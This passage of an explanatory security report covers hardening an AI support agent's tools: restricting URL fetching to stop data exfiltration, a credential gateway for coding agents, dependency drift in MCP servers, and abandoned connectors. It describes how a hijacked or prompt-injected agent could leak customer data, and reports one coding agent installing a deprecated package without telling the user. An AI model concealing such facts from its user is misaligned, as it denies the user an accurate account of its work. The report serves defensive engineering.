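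To prevent this, the company could allow requests only to its own folder instead of the whole host. The proxy would then have to read the full web address, which an encrypted connection normally hides from it. It would be simpler to replace `fetch_url` with a tool that accepts only the number of a user guide, and to have ordinary code build the address. If there are 500 guides, each request can carry at most $\log_2 500 \approx 9$ bits, and only to someone who can see the log of requests to that folder.

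The two internal machines also need checking. If the page of current faults let readers post publicly visible comments and the tool could submit one, the attacker could use it to publish customer data. An administrator therefore has to check what a host can pass on, and to whom, before adding it to the list.

### Keeping credentials outside the agent

*phantom secrets*, an open-source credential gateway for coding agents, gives the agent's process placeholder tokens instead of real keys and routes its requests through a proxy on the same machine. The proxy checks that each request belongs to the current session, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request over an encrypted connection. A stolen placeholder is useless without the proxy, which shuts down when the session ends.

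In the support agent, `send_email` could hold a placeholder instead of the mail password. An attacker who took over its process could still send mail through the gateway, just as a hijacked OpenSSH child process can request a signature without getting the private key. But the attacker couldn't copy the password and use it later from another computer. Nor could they bypass the gateway's rules, so the company could use the gateway to enforce a limit on recipients that a flawed mail tool might ignore.

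The gateway has to tie each credential to one destination. Otherwise it could send the mail password to an attacker's server, just as Contentful's connector could send its access token to one. The gateway also needs its own sandbox or machine, because it holds all the company's credentials for the agent. If it ran under the same account as the tools, code in a hijacked tool might be able to read those credentials.

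### Connectors that change after installation

A company that installs someone else's connector depends on the developer's choices and on its own settings. *Where Apollo MCP Server Stands on the OWASP MCP Top 10* (Lawrence, August 2026) checks Apollo's server against ten risks listed by OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance. Lawrence works for Apollo, which wrote the server, but concludes that the design alone removes only one risk, command injection, because each tool is a typed query and the server never passes text to a command line. The other nine depend on how the customer configures and deploys the server.

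The code can also change without anyone noticing. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports that James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight found this happening in the company's lab, on an MCP server on an administrator's workstation. The server was set to run one fixed release and its configuration file stayed the same, but over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies (the third-party packages it needs). A third of its 69 packages changed version, including those for cryptography and login tokens.

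The cause was that uvx, the program that launched Corelight's server, didn't use the server's lock file. Semgrep's *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool?* explains that a *lock file* records the exact version of every package, including the packages that other packages need. A project's list of dependencies, by contrast, often permits a range of versions. Whenever uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it chose versions of the roughly 60 underlying packages afresh from a public registry.

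In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), the developer of an MCP server traced a fault to uvx, which had been updating the server's dependencies automatically. He fixed it by pinning one package to an exact version.

The changed code that Corelight found was not malicious, but a malicious package would have arrived in the same way. The MCP servers on that workstation made over 1,600 connections in a week to 11 management systems, including the firewall, and any code in their dependencies ran with the same access. In June 2026 a worm on the same public registry infected packages with MCP-related names and tried to steal the keys of AI coding assistants. A malicious version may be available for only minutes or hours before someone removes it, so a server that often fetches new code is more likely to download one.

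Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended setup fetched dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at every installation or image build. Help Net Security doesn't give separate counts for these groups, although a server that fetches packages only at installation is less exposed than one that fetches them at every launch. Lagermann says every administrator he has spoken to used at least one such server, but he doesn't say how many administrators that was.

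Freezing a server's code keeps its packages from changing. Corelight installed five servers once from their lock files and switched off updates. Over two weeks it started them 457 times, and the installed packages always matched the original list. However, frozen code also misses security fixes. On the day Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched. Lagermann has the servers he maintains checked for known vulnerabilities every night and updates them the next morning if necessary.

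Docker also pins the versions of servers in its MCP catalogue, and has AI agents review each proposed change before a person decides. It warns that these agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, for instance from comments in the code they read. A company that copies this arrangement should give the reviewing agents no credentials and no permission to approve changes.

### Abandoned connectors

Some connectors will never get a security fix. The flawed Puppeteer server belongs to a set of Anthropic example servers that the maintainers archived in May 2025. Glow Labs found four serious vulnerabilities in the set, and the maintainers replied that they no longer support it. Nobody has reported an attack that uses these flaws.

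AI coding agents still install the abandoned servers. When a developer asked for a connection to GitHub, one agent chose the archived server over the one GitHub maintains. Glow Labs examined sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned server. In 98% of them, the agent seems to have taken the name from the model's training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for it. The 98% doesn't measure how often agents choose abandoned servers, because the researchers looked only at sessions that involved one.

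Asking the agent to check a package before installing it isn't enough. In one session, the agent looked up a package, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

The abandoned packages have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so far fewer machines are affected. The npm registry lets owners withdraw a package only if it has had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, among other conditions. The abandoned GitHub server had 185,239 downloads in a week, so it will probably remain available.

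The support company can avoid both problems by having an administrator choose one maintained server for each service and install it from a lock file. It can then use its outbound rules to stop the tools' processes from reaching the public registries. If a server tries to fetch new code when it starts, the connection fails and an employee notices that a tool has stopped working. The administrator still has to install security updates, using a separate machine that can reach the registries but holds none of the agent's credentials.
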